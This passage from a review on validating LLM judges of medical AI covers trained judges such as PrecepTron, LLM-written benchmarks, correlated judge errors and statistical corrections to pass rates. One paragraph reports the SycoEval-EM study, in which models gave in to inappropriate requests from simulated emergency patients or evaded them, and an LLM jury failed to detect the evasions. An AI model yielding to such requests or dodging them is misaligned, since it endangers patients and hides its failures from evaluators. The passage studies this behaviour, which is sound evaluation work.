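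- **Published cases:** lists of possible diagnoses for difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, scored from 0 to 5
- **Landmark cases:** diagnostic reasoning, scored on a 19-point rubric
- **Management cases:** decisions about tests and treatment, each with its own rubric
- **Consultation notes:** the reasoning in notes on simulated patients, scored out of 10
- **Emergency cases:** diagnoses for real patients at a Boston hospital, scored from 0 to 5

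PrecepTron's training method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. A language model consists largely of big matrices of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in such a matrix, W. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds a correction, the product of two much narrower matrices:

adapted matrix = W + (α/r) × BA

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. PrecepTron uses r = 16, so B would be 5,000 by 16 and A would be 16 by 5,000. Training would then adjust 160,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 25 million. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. In PrecepTron α is 32, so the model adds (32/16)BA, or twice BA.

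The training had four steps:

1. Buckley and colleagues set aside 20% of each task's cases for training, or two cases if the task had fewer than ten. This gave 2 to 46 training cases per task.
2. They gave the model a response and its rubric, in the same prompt that it would later use as a judge.
3. They adjusted A and B to make the physicians' score a more likely output, leaving W unchanged.
4. They went through the training examples three times, then tested the model on the remaining cases.

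Each rubric got its own pair of corrections, except that the published and emergency cases shared a pair because they use the same scale. The training sets had more scored responses than cases. The two landmark cases, for example, came with 93.

Most responses in these studies were good, so a judge could do well in training by giving nearly everything a high score. To prevent this, Buckley and colleagues divided the training examples into low, middle and high scores, and repeated examples in each smaller group until it matched the largest group or reached five times its original size. If a task had 80 high scores, 15 middle ones and 5 low ones, the judge would train on 80, 75 and 25, and the share of low scores would rise from 5% to 14%.

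This balancing clearly helped on only one task, consultation notes, where weighted kappa averaged 0.72 with balancing and 0.51 without it. On the other four tasks, kappa was almost the same either way, and on three of them the unbalanced version agreed with physicians slightly more often (for example, 95% versus 93% on the published cases).

### PrecepTron's results

The table shows how often each judge agreed with the physicians' scores, with weighted kappa in brackets.

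| Task | Qwen3-32B before training | PrecepTron | Best single frontier judge | Three-judge ensemble | Physicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published cases | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | GPT-5, 87% (0.65) | 83% | 92% (0.68) |
| Landmark cases | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 68% (0.80) | 44% | 67% (0.92) |
| Management cases | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | Claude Opus 4.6, 84% (0.88) | About level with PrecepTron | 95% (0.90) |
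| Consultation notes | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | Claude Opus 4.6, 82% (0.81) | About level with PrecepTron | 77% (0.83) |
| Emergency cases | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | Claude Opus 4.6, 91% (0.77) | About level with PrecepTron | 88% (0.66) |

Training raised agreement on every task, by 4 to 15 percentage points, and made PrecepTron, a fairly small open-weight model, competitive with the best commercial ones. This matters to hospitals because they can run PrecepTron on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and keep patient data on site.

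These percentages use a loose definition of agreement, though. On the 0–5 scale, any score within one point counts as agreement, and elsewhere any score within 10% of the maximum does. Physicians gave the published cases an average of 88% of the maximum, so a judge that gave every response a 4 would agree with them at least about three quarters of the time.

PrecepTron does less well when measured by kappa. On the emergency cases, its kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60 after training, while the three frontier judges had kappas between 0.72 and 0.77. Agreement can rise while weighted kappa falls if a judge's disagreements become fewer but larger. On the management cases, even Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model with no training on physicians' scores, had a higher kappa (0.83) than PrecepTron. The result for consultation notes may also be partly luck, since the same training recipe averaged 0.72 over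 three runs, below the 0.80 in the table.

The ensemble is an LLM jury that averages the scores of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. PrecepTron beat it by 92% to 83% on the published cases and by 61% to 44% on the landmark cases. The landmark result shows how averaging can make a jury do worse than its best judge. Gemini alone beat both the ensemble and PrecepTron, and its average score was the same as the physicians', 74%. But GPT-5 averaged 59% and Claude 57%, which brought the mean of the three down to about 63%. That is 11 points below the physicians' average, too large a gap to count as agreement.

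The comparison favored PrecepTron, which was trained on the physicians' scores, while the ensemble was given only the rubric. A fairer test would calibrate the ensemble on the same training examples, for instance with the isotonic regression that Rouillard and colleagues used in Johannesburg. Calibration might remove much of PrecepTron's advantage where the frontier judges were simply too strict.

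The comparison with physicians also favours the judges somewhat. For many responses, the judges were compared with a score that physicians had reconciled or averaged, while individual physicians were compared with each other. PrecepTron's lead of three or four points over physicians on consultation notes and emergency cases is therefore weak evidence that it grades better than a physician.

Two of the tasks also had very few test cases. The 185 landmark responses in the test set concern four cases, and the management responses concern three. Buckley and colleagues calculated their uncertainty by resampling responses, not cases, so their intervals don't reflect how much the results might change with different patients.

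### Can a better prompt do the same job?

Buckley and colleagues also tried two ways to improve Qwen3-32B by changing only its prompt, and neither helped consistently. Adding five physician-scored examples to the prompt raised agreement on some tasks but lowered it from 76% to 67% on consultation notes. GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that work best, lowered agreement on the management cases from 72% to 63%.

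This is good evidence that training beats these two methods for this model, but not that it beats prompting in general. Five examples provide much less information than the 93 that PrecepTron was trained on for the landmark cases. GEPA also had to split its training cases between writing prompts and choosing among them, which left one case for each on tasks with only two. The Mayo Clinic judge, which used a stronger model and detailed rules from physicians, reached a kappa of 0.852 without any training on scores.

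Bokov and colleagues got mixed results when they tuned the prompts of their AI Consilium judge, GPT-OSS-120B, to match six physicians' scores, which ranged from 0 to 3. For each criterion, an LLM wrote 25 variations on the starting prompts. The researchers selected the variation that brought the judge's scores closest to the physicians' on 80 training cases, then tested it on 30 other cases.

| Average error on the 30 validation cases | Best starting prompt | Best evolved prompt |
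|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Management | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Use of the patient's data | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Coherence of reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Final conclusion | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Prioritizing problems | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 1.07 |

Across all nine criteria, including one for the choice of specialists, the judge's average error was 0.78 with the selected prompts and 0.86 with no extra guidance. The researchers' starting prompts did slightly worse than no extra guidance, with an average error of 0.90.

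Tuning separately for each criterion makes sense, since a judge can be too harsh on one and too lenient on another. But the gains didn't extend to safety, where the error fell only from 0.78 to 0.73 on the training cases and rose on the validation cases. The validation figures seem to rest on very few ratings, so the small changes for safety and prioritization could be noise.

Bokov and colleagues also acknowledge that several of the tuned prompts showed "semantic drift", meaning their wording had moved away from what the criterion was supposed to measure. Telling the judge to avoid the top score could reduce its average error without helping it recognize a dangerous treatment plan.

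### Smaller judges trained on physicians' verdicts

In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on many more physician verdicts. Their Chinese benchmark has 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. They trained Qwen3-8B on 52,209 verdicts about whether an answer met a criterion, updating all of its weights instead of using LoRA. They tested it on 82,500 verdicts about answers from 11 models that weren't in the training data. Two separate groups of physicians had graded those answers.

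| Macro-F1 | Physician group 1 | Physician group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 0.844 | 0.808 |

The two groups of physicians had an average agreement of 0.772 with each other across the 11 models, and the trained judge agreed with each group more than that. Even the untrained Qwen3-8B agreed with physicians more than GPT-5.1 did, partly because GPT-5.1 was too strict. It marked 37% of criteria as met, while the physician groups marked 51% and 54%.

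The test shows that the judge can grade answers from new models, but it probably doesn't show that the judge can grade answers to new cases. The physicians graded answers from 23 models to the same 250 cases. Zheng and colleagues trained the judge on answers from 12 of those models and tested it on answers from the other 11, so it had probably seen the same cases and criteria in training. If answers nearly always failed a criterion, the judge could have learned to mark that criterion as not met without properly checking new answers against it.

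Zheng and colleagues still use GPT-5.1 as their main judge, partly because it hasn't learned from the benchmark's own physicians. Both judges rank GPT-5.2 first among the 11 models, but the choice of judge changes one of the top three.

The French study comes closest to comparing training on medical text with training on physicians' labels, because it also trained a small general model, Phi-3.5-mini, to be a judge. A clinician labelled 100 of the 184 training examples, and the researchers made the other 84 by swapping answers between questions or paraphrasing reference answers. They first trained Phi to reproduce the labels, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model gives several verdicts on the same answer and training favours the ones that match the label.

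| | Right answers accepted (of 150) | Wrong answers accepted (of 350) | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini before training | 147 | 262 | 47.0% | 0.15 |
| After learning the labels | 137 | 216 | 54.2% | 0.21 |
| After reinforcement learning | 95 | 88 | 71.4% | 0.36 |
| MedGemma-27B | 108 | 99 | 71.8% | 0.39 |

After training on 100 clinician labels, Phi, a general model with 3.8 billion parameters, judged almost as well as a medical model with 27 billion. That is impressive for so few labels, and the training questions came from a different source than the test questions. But much of the gain came from accepting fewer answers, and Phi rejected 52 correct answers that it had accepted before training. Belmadani and colleagues found a significant improvement in accuracy but not in F1 or in correlation with the physician.

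### Medicine or one panel's habits?

Training on two landmark cases raised PrecepTron's agreement with physicians on four others, whose diagnoses ranged from pernicious anaemia to an infected heart valve. A model can't learn much medicine from two cases, so PrecepTron most likely learned how the physicians used the 19-point rubric, such as how much evidence a response needed to earn a point.

Learning those habits is useful for extending a study without bringing its graders back. Buckley and colleagues used PrecepTron to regrade the responses from five published studies, and it reproduced the main findings of all five. This isn't independent confirmation, because PrecepTron, as they acknowledge, inherits each panel's preferences and biases. If the original physicians graded too generously, PrecepTron's grades will also be too high.

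One of their examples suggests that this happened. They gave GPT-5 only the opening words of a published case about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue. GPT-5 suggested an overactive thyroid with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), atrial fibrillation from age-related changes in the heart, and atrial flutter. Her actual diagnosis was a hole between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart, a complication of earlier treatment for atrial fibrillation. PrecepTron gave the list 5 out of 5, which the rubric reserves for lists containing the correct diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgment that may reflect lenient grading by the physicians whose scores PrecepTron learned to reproduce.

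A single example can't show how common such errors are. But on the published cases, the physicians gave an average score of 88%, while the three frontier judges' averages ranged from 71% to 80%. Either the frontier judges were too harsh or the physicians were too generous. PrecepTron's closer agreement with the physicians doesn't settle which, because its training rewarded it for matching them.

A second panel of physicians who had no part in the training would provide better evidence. They could grade the same held-out responses, and researchers could check how much of PrecepTron's improvement remained. *ClinConsensus* compared its judge with two groups of physicians, and training raised the judge's macro-F1 by 0.062 against one group and by 0.037 against the other. If the training labels came only from the first group, more than half of the gain carried over to physicians whose verdicts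 the judge had never seen. The result is only weak evidence about new panels if the labels came from both groups.

Buckley and colleagues suggest training versions of PrecepTron on different panels, for example specialists instead of generalists. If two versions scored the same responses differently, researchers would learn which of a study's conclusions depend on who did the grading.

Grading a new task is a harder test for a judge than grading new cases of a familiar one. Buckley and colleagues tested PrecepTron only on new cases from tasks it had trained on, and they warn that validating a judge on one task doesn't validate it for another. It would be more plausible that a judge had learned some clinical reasoning if training on diagnostic cases also made it better at grading treatment plans, with a different rubric and different physicians.

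Researchers could separate the effects of medical text and physicians' scores by making four versions of one general model: one unchanged, one trained on medical text, one trained on physicians' scores and one trained on both. They could plant errors in good answers, such as a tenfold overdose or a missing allergy, and see which versions give the altered answers lower scores. A judge that had learned only how lenient or strict a panel is would give higher or lower scores overall, but would be no better than the unchanged model at telling the dangerous answers from the originals.

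## Can a medical benchmark do without physician labels?

A medical benchmark can do without physician labels when something else establishes the right answers, such as a published formula or an error that the researchers planted. Agreement among LLM judges isn't a substitute, because the judges can all make the same mistake.

Some benchmarks have an answer key that no physician has checked, but a physician can still test it case by case. Others have no known right answers, for example when patients ask a chatbot open-ended questions and nobody has written down what a good reply should contain. Physicians then have to decide what counts as right before they can judge the replies, and the HealthBench data show how often they disagree.

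MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes, relied on unchecked labels. To produce them, GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the patient's details, and a script computed the score. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels are wrong or impossible to compute from the note. Scoring leading models against the original labels understated their accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points.

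Finding some of these errors doesn't require a physician. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, fixed more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators, and anyone can compare a formula with its published version. It is harder to decide whether a patient's note supports a diagnosis that adds a point to the score, and doing so often requires clinical judgment.

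### Unanimous but wrong

Suppose three judges grade 100 answers. All three pass the same 95 and correctly fail the other 5. The 95 may all be sound, or 15 of them may contain an error that all three judges miss, such as a dose that a recent guideline has changed.

| | All 95 are sound | 15 of the 95 contain a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that all three judges pass | 95 | 95 |
| Agreement between judges | 100% | 100% |
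| Sound answers | 95 | 80 |
| Bad answers caught | 5 of 5 | 5 of 20 |

A unanimous jury of LLM judges casts the same votes whether it is right or wrong, so no analysis of the votes can distinguish the two cases. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that vote entropy, a measure of how evenly a jury is split, is zero in both.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a general version of this result. Let θ be the share of answers that are sound. The probability of any pattern of votes, v, is:

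P(v) = θ × P(v | sound) + (1 − θ) × P(v | unsound)

Researchers can observe only the left side of the equation. If the votes have the same distribution for sound and unsound answers, both probabilities on the right equal P(v), and the equation holds for every θ from 0 to 1. Researchers therefore can't rule out any value of θ from the votes alone. Assuming that sound answers get at least as many passes on average as unsound ones doesn't help, because the averages could still be equal.

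Real judges are rarely that uninformative, but researchers need outside evidence to know how informative they are. Suppose a jury passes 95% of answers, and separate tests have shown that it fails at least a share b of unsound ones. Chen and colleagues' bounds then imply that at least 1 − 0.05/b of the answers are sound. If the jury fails half of the unsound answers, at least 90% of all answers are sound. If it fails only a quarter, that minimum drops to 80%, as in the table's second case. Measuring b requires answers already known to be unsound.

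A jury in *SycoEval-EM* (2026) seems to have had a blind spot of this kind. The study tested whether 19 models gave in to inappropriate requests from simulated emergency patients. The majority vote of three judges agreed almost perfectly with each of two physicians on whether a model gave in (Cohen's kappa of 0.96 and 0.94). But the physicians found that the model had avoided the issue in 5 and 10 of the 95 conversations, while the jury found no such cases. Without the physicians, the study would have reported no evasion. The jury labelled more conversations as appropriate refusals than either physician did, so it probably counted some evasions as refusals.

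### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Statisticians have long tried to estimate raters' accuracy without knowing the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the best-known method, which was designed for errors in patient records. One of its first uses was on anaesthetists' ratings of 45 patients' health before surgery.

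The Dawid–Skene model gives each answer a hidden true label and each judge its own error rates. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the probability of a pattern of votes is:

P(votes) = θ × ∏ P(judge j's vote | sound) + (1 − θ) × ∏ P(judge j's vote | unsound)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the probabilities for all the judges. To fit the model, researchers can first treat the majority verdicts as correct and estimate each judge's error rates from them. They then recalculate how likely each answer is to be sound, giving more weight to judges that seem more accurate, and repeat both steps until the estimates barely change.

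Agreement between judges can reveal their accuracy. If two judges are each right with probability p and err independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree on 82% of answers, p could be 90% or 10%, because two judges that are nearly always wrong agree just as often as two that are nearly always right. Researchers therefore have to assume that judges are usually right. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes software that starts from a weak assumption that each rater is right about 60% of the time. This assumption is reasonable for routine answers, but it may be false for the fine clinical distinctions that matter most.

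The model also assumes that once the true label is fixed, one judge's error makes another's no more likely, which is why it can multiply the judges' probabilities. This assumption fails for LLM judges because their errors are correlated. In Kohli's study, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one.

Shared errors can make the estimates badly wrong. Suppose half the answers are sound, and three judges all misjudge the same 15% of answers, half of them sound and half unsound. On the rest, each judge is right 88% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge is right 75% of the time overall, but their votes look the same as those of three independent judges that are each right 90% of the time, so the Dawid–Skene method would estimate their accuracy at 90%. For the 100 answers in the earlier table, it would estimate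 that all three judges are perfect.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests for a disease that no test can identify with certainty. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 sets of results from four tests, two of which tended to err together on patients with the disease. A model that assumed the tests erred independently typically overestimated the sensitivity of those two, by a median of 9 percentage points, and underestimated the specificity of the other two. A similar analysis of LLM judges could overrate those that share errors and underrate those that dissent.

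Standard checks identified the correlated pair of tests only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly picked the two independent tests 50% to 65% of the time. Other models allow for dependence, but *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ones as difficult to implement. Analysts also generally can't allow for dependence between every pair of tests at once, because the data don't contain enough information to estimate all of those dependencies.

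### MedEvalArena, a benchmark that LLMs write and judge

Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) go further than most researchers in replacing physicians. In MedEvalArena, the benchmark they present in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, six LLMs write the questions, vote on whether they are valid and then take the exam.

Each of the six models wrote difficult multiple-choice questions in the style of specialty board exams, with an answer and an explanation. All six then judged every question, including their own, and could see the answer and explanation as they did so. A question was accepted if at least four judges called it logically valid and at least four scored its medical accuracy 3 or higher out of 5. The models kept writing until each had 50 accepted questions, and then all six answered all 300.

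The table also gives each judge's leave-one-out agreement, which is how often its verdict on logical validity matched the consensus of the other five.

| Model | Its questions accepted | Leave-one-out agreement | Examination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55 of 58 (94.8%) | 87.0% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 of 65 (92.3%) | 86.2% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 of 66 (83.3%) | 78.8% | 91.7% |
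| Kimi K2 Thinking | 67 of 105 (63.8%) | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Grok 4 | 51 of 91 (56.0%) | 83.2% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57 of 124 (46.0%) | 72.5% | 88.3% |

The examination scores didn't differ significantly, but the acceptance rates varied widely. Prem and colleagues suggest that writing valid questions may therefore be a useful additional test of medical reasoning. That is plausible, but the acceptance rate measures whether LLMs accept a question, which may depend on its difficulty. On average, the six models correctly answered 96% of Gemini's questions, which were the easiest, and 84% of Claude's, which were the hardest.

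Prem and colleagues call the leave-one-out agreement moderate, but it is less impressive compared with what a judge could get by accepting every question. The full jury accepted 345 of the 509 questions, and any question with at least four votes out of six still has a majority when one judge is left out. Such a judge would therefore have matched the other five on at least 68% of the questions, not far below DeepSeek's 72.5%.

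### Why approved questions are easier

Prem and colleagues tested the effect of requiring higher scores for medical accuracy. The last column is the average examination score of the six models.

| Requirement | Questions left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| At least four judges give 4 or 5 | 297 | 88.5% |
| At least four judges give 5 | 232 | 91.2% |
| All six judges give 5 | 79 | 98.3% |

If questions were kept only when the judges were unanimous, the models would make almost no mistakes on those that remained. One benign explanation is that stricter judging removes flawed questions. When the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the medically correct answer loses the point, so removing the question should raise scores.

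But the judges also tended to give higher accuracy ratings to questions they could answer. Claude was 33 percentage points more likely to give a question top marks for accuracy if it had answered the question correctly. The difference was 29 points for Gemini, 21 for DeepSeek and 17 for GPT-5.1. Grok and Kimi showed no clear link. The analysis adjusted for differences between questions, so the link isn't explained only by good questions being both easier to answer and more highly rated. Prem and colleagues caution that they ran this analysis after seeing the results and that it doesn't establish cause.

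A likely reason is that a judge that would have chosen a different answer is more likely to mark the official one wrong. Sometimes the judge will be right, but if most of the judges share a misconception, they may reject a sound question that exposes it. They may also accept a question whose official answer contains the same misconception, and then get full marks as examinees for giving that answer. Both errors are hard to detect when the same models write, judge and answer the questions.

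### What the physicians checked

Five board-certified physicians answered 90 of the 300 accepted questions, 15 from each author. When two physicians answered the same question and disagreed, a third settled it. The physicians' final answers matched the official ones on 77 questions (86%). Since each question had five options, this is good evidence that most of the official answers were right.

The physicians could also flag questions that seemed medically inaccurate or illogical, and they flagged 17 of the 90. A sixth physician reviewed those 17 and upheld the official answer every time. This is encouraging because these were the questions most likely to be wrong. But with only 17 reviews, the 95% interval for the share of flagged questions with a wrong answer runs from 0 to about 20%.

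The sixth physician also had access to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for searching and summarizing medical research. The tool may have helped the physician find the correct answer, but it could make the same errors as the models that wrote and approved the questions. A second reviewer working from guidelines and research papers without AI would have made the check more independent.

No physician systematically assessed the 164 rejected questions, a limitation Prem and colleagues acknowledge. The physicians' results therefore help show how many bad questions the jury accepted, but not how many good ones it rejected. If the judges reject questions they can't answer, the rejected questions could include some of the best tests for gaps in the models' knowledge.

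### Circular validation

An LLM judge must itself be checked for medical accuracy, a problem Kocaman and colleagues call "circular validation." If another LLM does the checking, high agreement may mean only that the two models judge alike.

In their study of incomplete answers, DeLucia and colleagues used GPT-4.1's verdicts on which items in the physicians' checklists each answer covered as their reference for HealthBench. They also had three other LLMs judge the same answers with the same checklists, but excluded this test from their main results as circular.

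| Judge | AUC with the same checklist | AUC with other rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.93 | 0.58 to 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.91 | 0.53 to 0.65 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.85 | 0.50 to 0.59 |

The AUC of 0.93 means that GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 mostly agreed about which answers covered the items on a list. It doesn't show that a judge was very good at telling complete answers from incomplete ones, as an AUC that high normally would. If both models gave an answer credit for a warning that it stated only vaguely, their agreement would still raise the AUC.

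The high figures aren't entirely an artefact, because physicians wrote the checklists and looking for a listed item is easier than deciding what is missing. On the study's other dataset, where clinicians had graded the omissions, the same checklist method had an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.51. But the judges also had to write their own checklists there, so the drop can't be attributed to circularity alone. Having physicians apply the HealthBench checklists to some of the same answers would separate the two explanations.

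### What judges can do without labels

Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. If one judge passes an answer and another fails it, at least one is wrong, assuming the answer is either acceptable or not. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes using this logic to detect unreliable judges without labels.

In MedEvalArena, DeepSeek disagreed with the other five judges' consensus on the validity of 27.5% of the questions. Either DeepSeek or the consensus must therefore have been wrong on at least half of those, or about 14% of all the questions, but the votes can't show which. If the two had agreed on every question, the votes would not have proved that either made any errors. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that no alarm based on disagreement between judges can detect a mistake they all share.

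Disagreements between labels can also help physicians decide which cases to review first. To audit MedCalc-Bench, Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each score using web search and a code tool, without seeing the original label. The researchers kept a new label if at least four copies agreed. Physicians then calculated the scores for 50 of the cases where the new and original labels differed most, usually without seeing either label. The new labels matched the physicians' answers in 74% of these cases, and the original labels matched in 20%.

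The audit was an efficient way to find errors, but those percentages don't describe the whole benchmark, because the researchers chose cases where at least one label had to be wrong. The new labels also differed from the physician's on 13 of the 50 cases, even though at least four of the five copies had agreed on each label. Some of those mismatches may be the physician's mistake, since only one physician reviewed each case. Because physicians didn't review cases where the old and new labels matched, an error that GPT-4 and Gemini both made would remain in the benchmark.

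Researchers who use a jury this way should keep each judge's verdict, not just the number of passes. Chen and colleagues point out that the meaning of two passes and two fails depends on which judges are more reliable. Hossain and colleagues give less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same mistakes, but they need trusted labels to identify those judges.

Without physician labels, a jury can help a hospital choose which 100 of 10,000 chatbot replies a physician should read first. Even if the jury unanimously passes the other 9,900, the hospital won't know how many are unsafe unless physicians read some of them too.

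## How many physician labels are needed, and how should they be used?

The number of physician labels a study needs depends on what its scores will be used to decide. About 100 labels can show roughly how often a medical system's answers are acceptable. Comparing several systems takes at least that many labels per system. Checking whether a judge catches rare, dangerous answers can take thousands, unless researchers deliberately search for such answers or create them.

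### A validation procedure

1. Define the decision first, because it determines which errors matter. A hospital choosing between two chatbots needs the difference between their scores to be right. A hospital that will show patients every answer the judge passes needs to know how many of those are dangerous. Pakull and colleagues' German audit took this approach when it counted how many verdicts would change if a judge replaced the experts.
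2. Sample answers at random from the cases the system will meet, then add dangerous ones. If 1% of answers are dangerous, physicians would have to label about 3,000 random answers to find 30. Researchers can instead take extra answers on high-risk topics, giving them less weight in the overall pass rate. They can also plant errors of known severity and report those results separately.
3. Have at least three physicians who know the field rate each answer, without seeing the judge's verdicts or one another's. In their scoping review, Li and colleagues suggest adding physicians until each new one changes the measured agreement by less than 0.05. Agreement can settle at a low level, though, in which case the criteria may need rewriting.
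4. Compare the judge with the physicians on each criterion separately, and count its lenient and strict errors separately too.
5. Record the exact version of the judge and its prompt. Repeat the check when either changes, when medical guidelines change or when the judge starts grading a new model. Li and colleagues also recommend regularly rerunning a fixed set of cases with known answers, and investigating if the results move by more than 5%. None of the 49 studies they reviewed tested whether a judge's performance stayed stable over time.

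*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* follows much of this procedure. The researchers drew three cases at random from each of 53 conditions, and three senior physicians who hadn't written the criteria graded the answers blind. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the physicians' majority was 0.86 overall but only 0.70 on the criterion of whether an answer correctly applied medical evidence to the patient. The physicians also agreed least with one another on that criterion.

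Other benchmarks rely on much smaller checks. In *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), two physicians checked 50 of the 2,756 cases and 292 of the 16,702 criteria, and the benchmark adds new cases every week. If the sample mirrors the benchmark, only about 70 of the 292 criteria concern communication, context or safety. The number of cases matters as well as the number of labels. PrecepTron could learn a panel's grading habits from as few as two cases per task, but more are needed to test how a judge will do on other patients.

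### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 85% of a system's answers. Physicians have labelled some of them, and on those the judge accepts 95% of the good answers and rejects 60% of the bad ones. Its passes are a mixture of good answers that it accepted and bad answers that it missed, so if θ is the true share of good answers:

0.85 = 0.95θ + (1 − 0.60)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

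θ = (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges, with a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and its pass rate.

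The correction here is only three points because the judge's two kinds of error partly cancel. Out of 1,000 answers, it would pass about 73 bad ones and reject about 41 good ones. The formula corrects the total but can't identify which bad answers the judge passed.

The accuracy of the corrected rate also depends on how accurately we estimate the share of bad answers the judge rejects. The table shows how uncertainty in the 60% figure alone affects the corrected rate.

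| Bad answers labelled | Random answers needed to find them | 95% interval for the 60% | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 110 | 39% to 81% | 70% to 87% |
| 80 | 440 | 49% to 71% | 77% to 85% |
| 200 | 1,100 | 53% to 67% | 79% to 84% |

Lee and colleagues show that researchers can get a narrower interval from the same number of labels by changing the mix of good and bad answers. In this example, about a third of the labelled answers should be bad, compared with 18% in a random sample. But nobody knows which answers are bad until a physician labels them. Labelling more of the answers that the judge rejected would make the judge seem to catch more bad answers than it does, unless the analysis allowed for it.

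Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval narrower than 10 points. But the judge in that example passes 30% of all answers and 30% of bad ones, so the corrected rate of good answers is zero. If the same judge graded a system with 67% good answers, their formula would give an interval about 16 points wide with 200 labels, and narrowing it to 10 points would take about 540 labels.

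A judge may also be reliable on routine answers and poor on hard ones, so a single pair of error rates would describe neither group well. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between groups of answers. The method suits medicine, but it requires physicians to label enough answers in each group.

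### Why a correction can reverse a ranking

A judge's error rates can differ between the systems it grades. Suppose 85% of system A's answers are good and 80% of system B's are. The judge accepts 95% of the good answers from both, but it rejects 80% of A's bad answers and only 40% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes are more fluent.

| | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 85% | 80% | +5 points |
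| Answers the judge passes | 84% | 88% | −4 points |
| Corrected with the average rate (60%) for both | 80% | 87% | −8 points |
| Corrected with each system's own rate | 85% | 80% | +5 points |

The judge's raw scores rank the worse system first, and a shared correction nearly doubles its apparent lead because the formula divides the gap between the systems by 0.95 + 0.60 − 1, or 0.55. This divisor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The worse the judge, the more a shared correction exaggerates any difference in how it grades the systems.

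Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but its raw score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's with Mistral Large as the judge and 11.5 points lower with Gemma 4 31B. A shared correction widened these gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with intervals that excluded a tie. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers (a J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53).

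Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. A large difference is a good reason to distrust a shared correction, but a small difference doesn't prove that the correction is safe. On mathematics questions, for example, the two models were almost tied and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded a tie.

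Medical benchmarks rarely collect the labels that would reveal this problem. *An evidence-traceable benchmark* checked its judge, gpt-oss-120b, only on answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then used it to rank ten systems. The check also covered only cases built from real laboratory reports, while nearly half of the available points came from simpler, standardized cases. Labels for one system can't show whether the judge treated all ten alike. The same physicians' time might have been better spent labeling fewer answers from each of several systems, ideally answers to the same questions.

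### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the physicians' own pass rate and uses the judge only to adjust it. In an improved version called PPI++:

estimate = physicians' pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on labelled answers)

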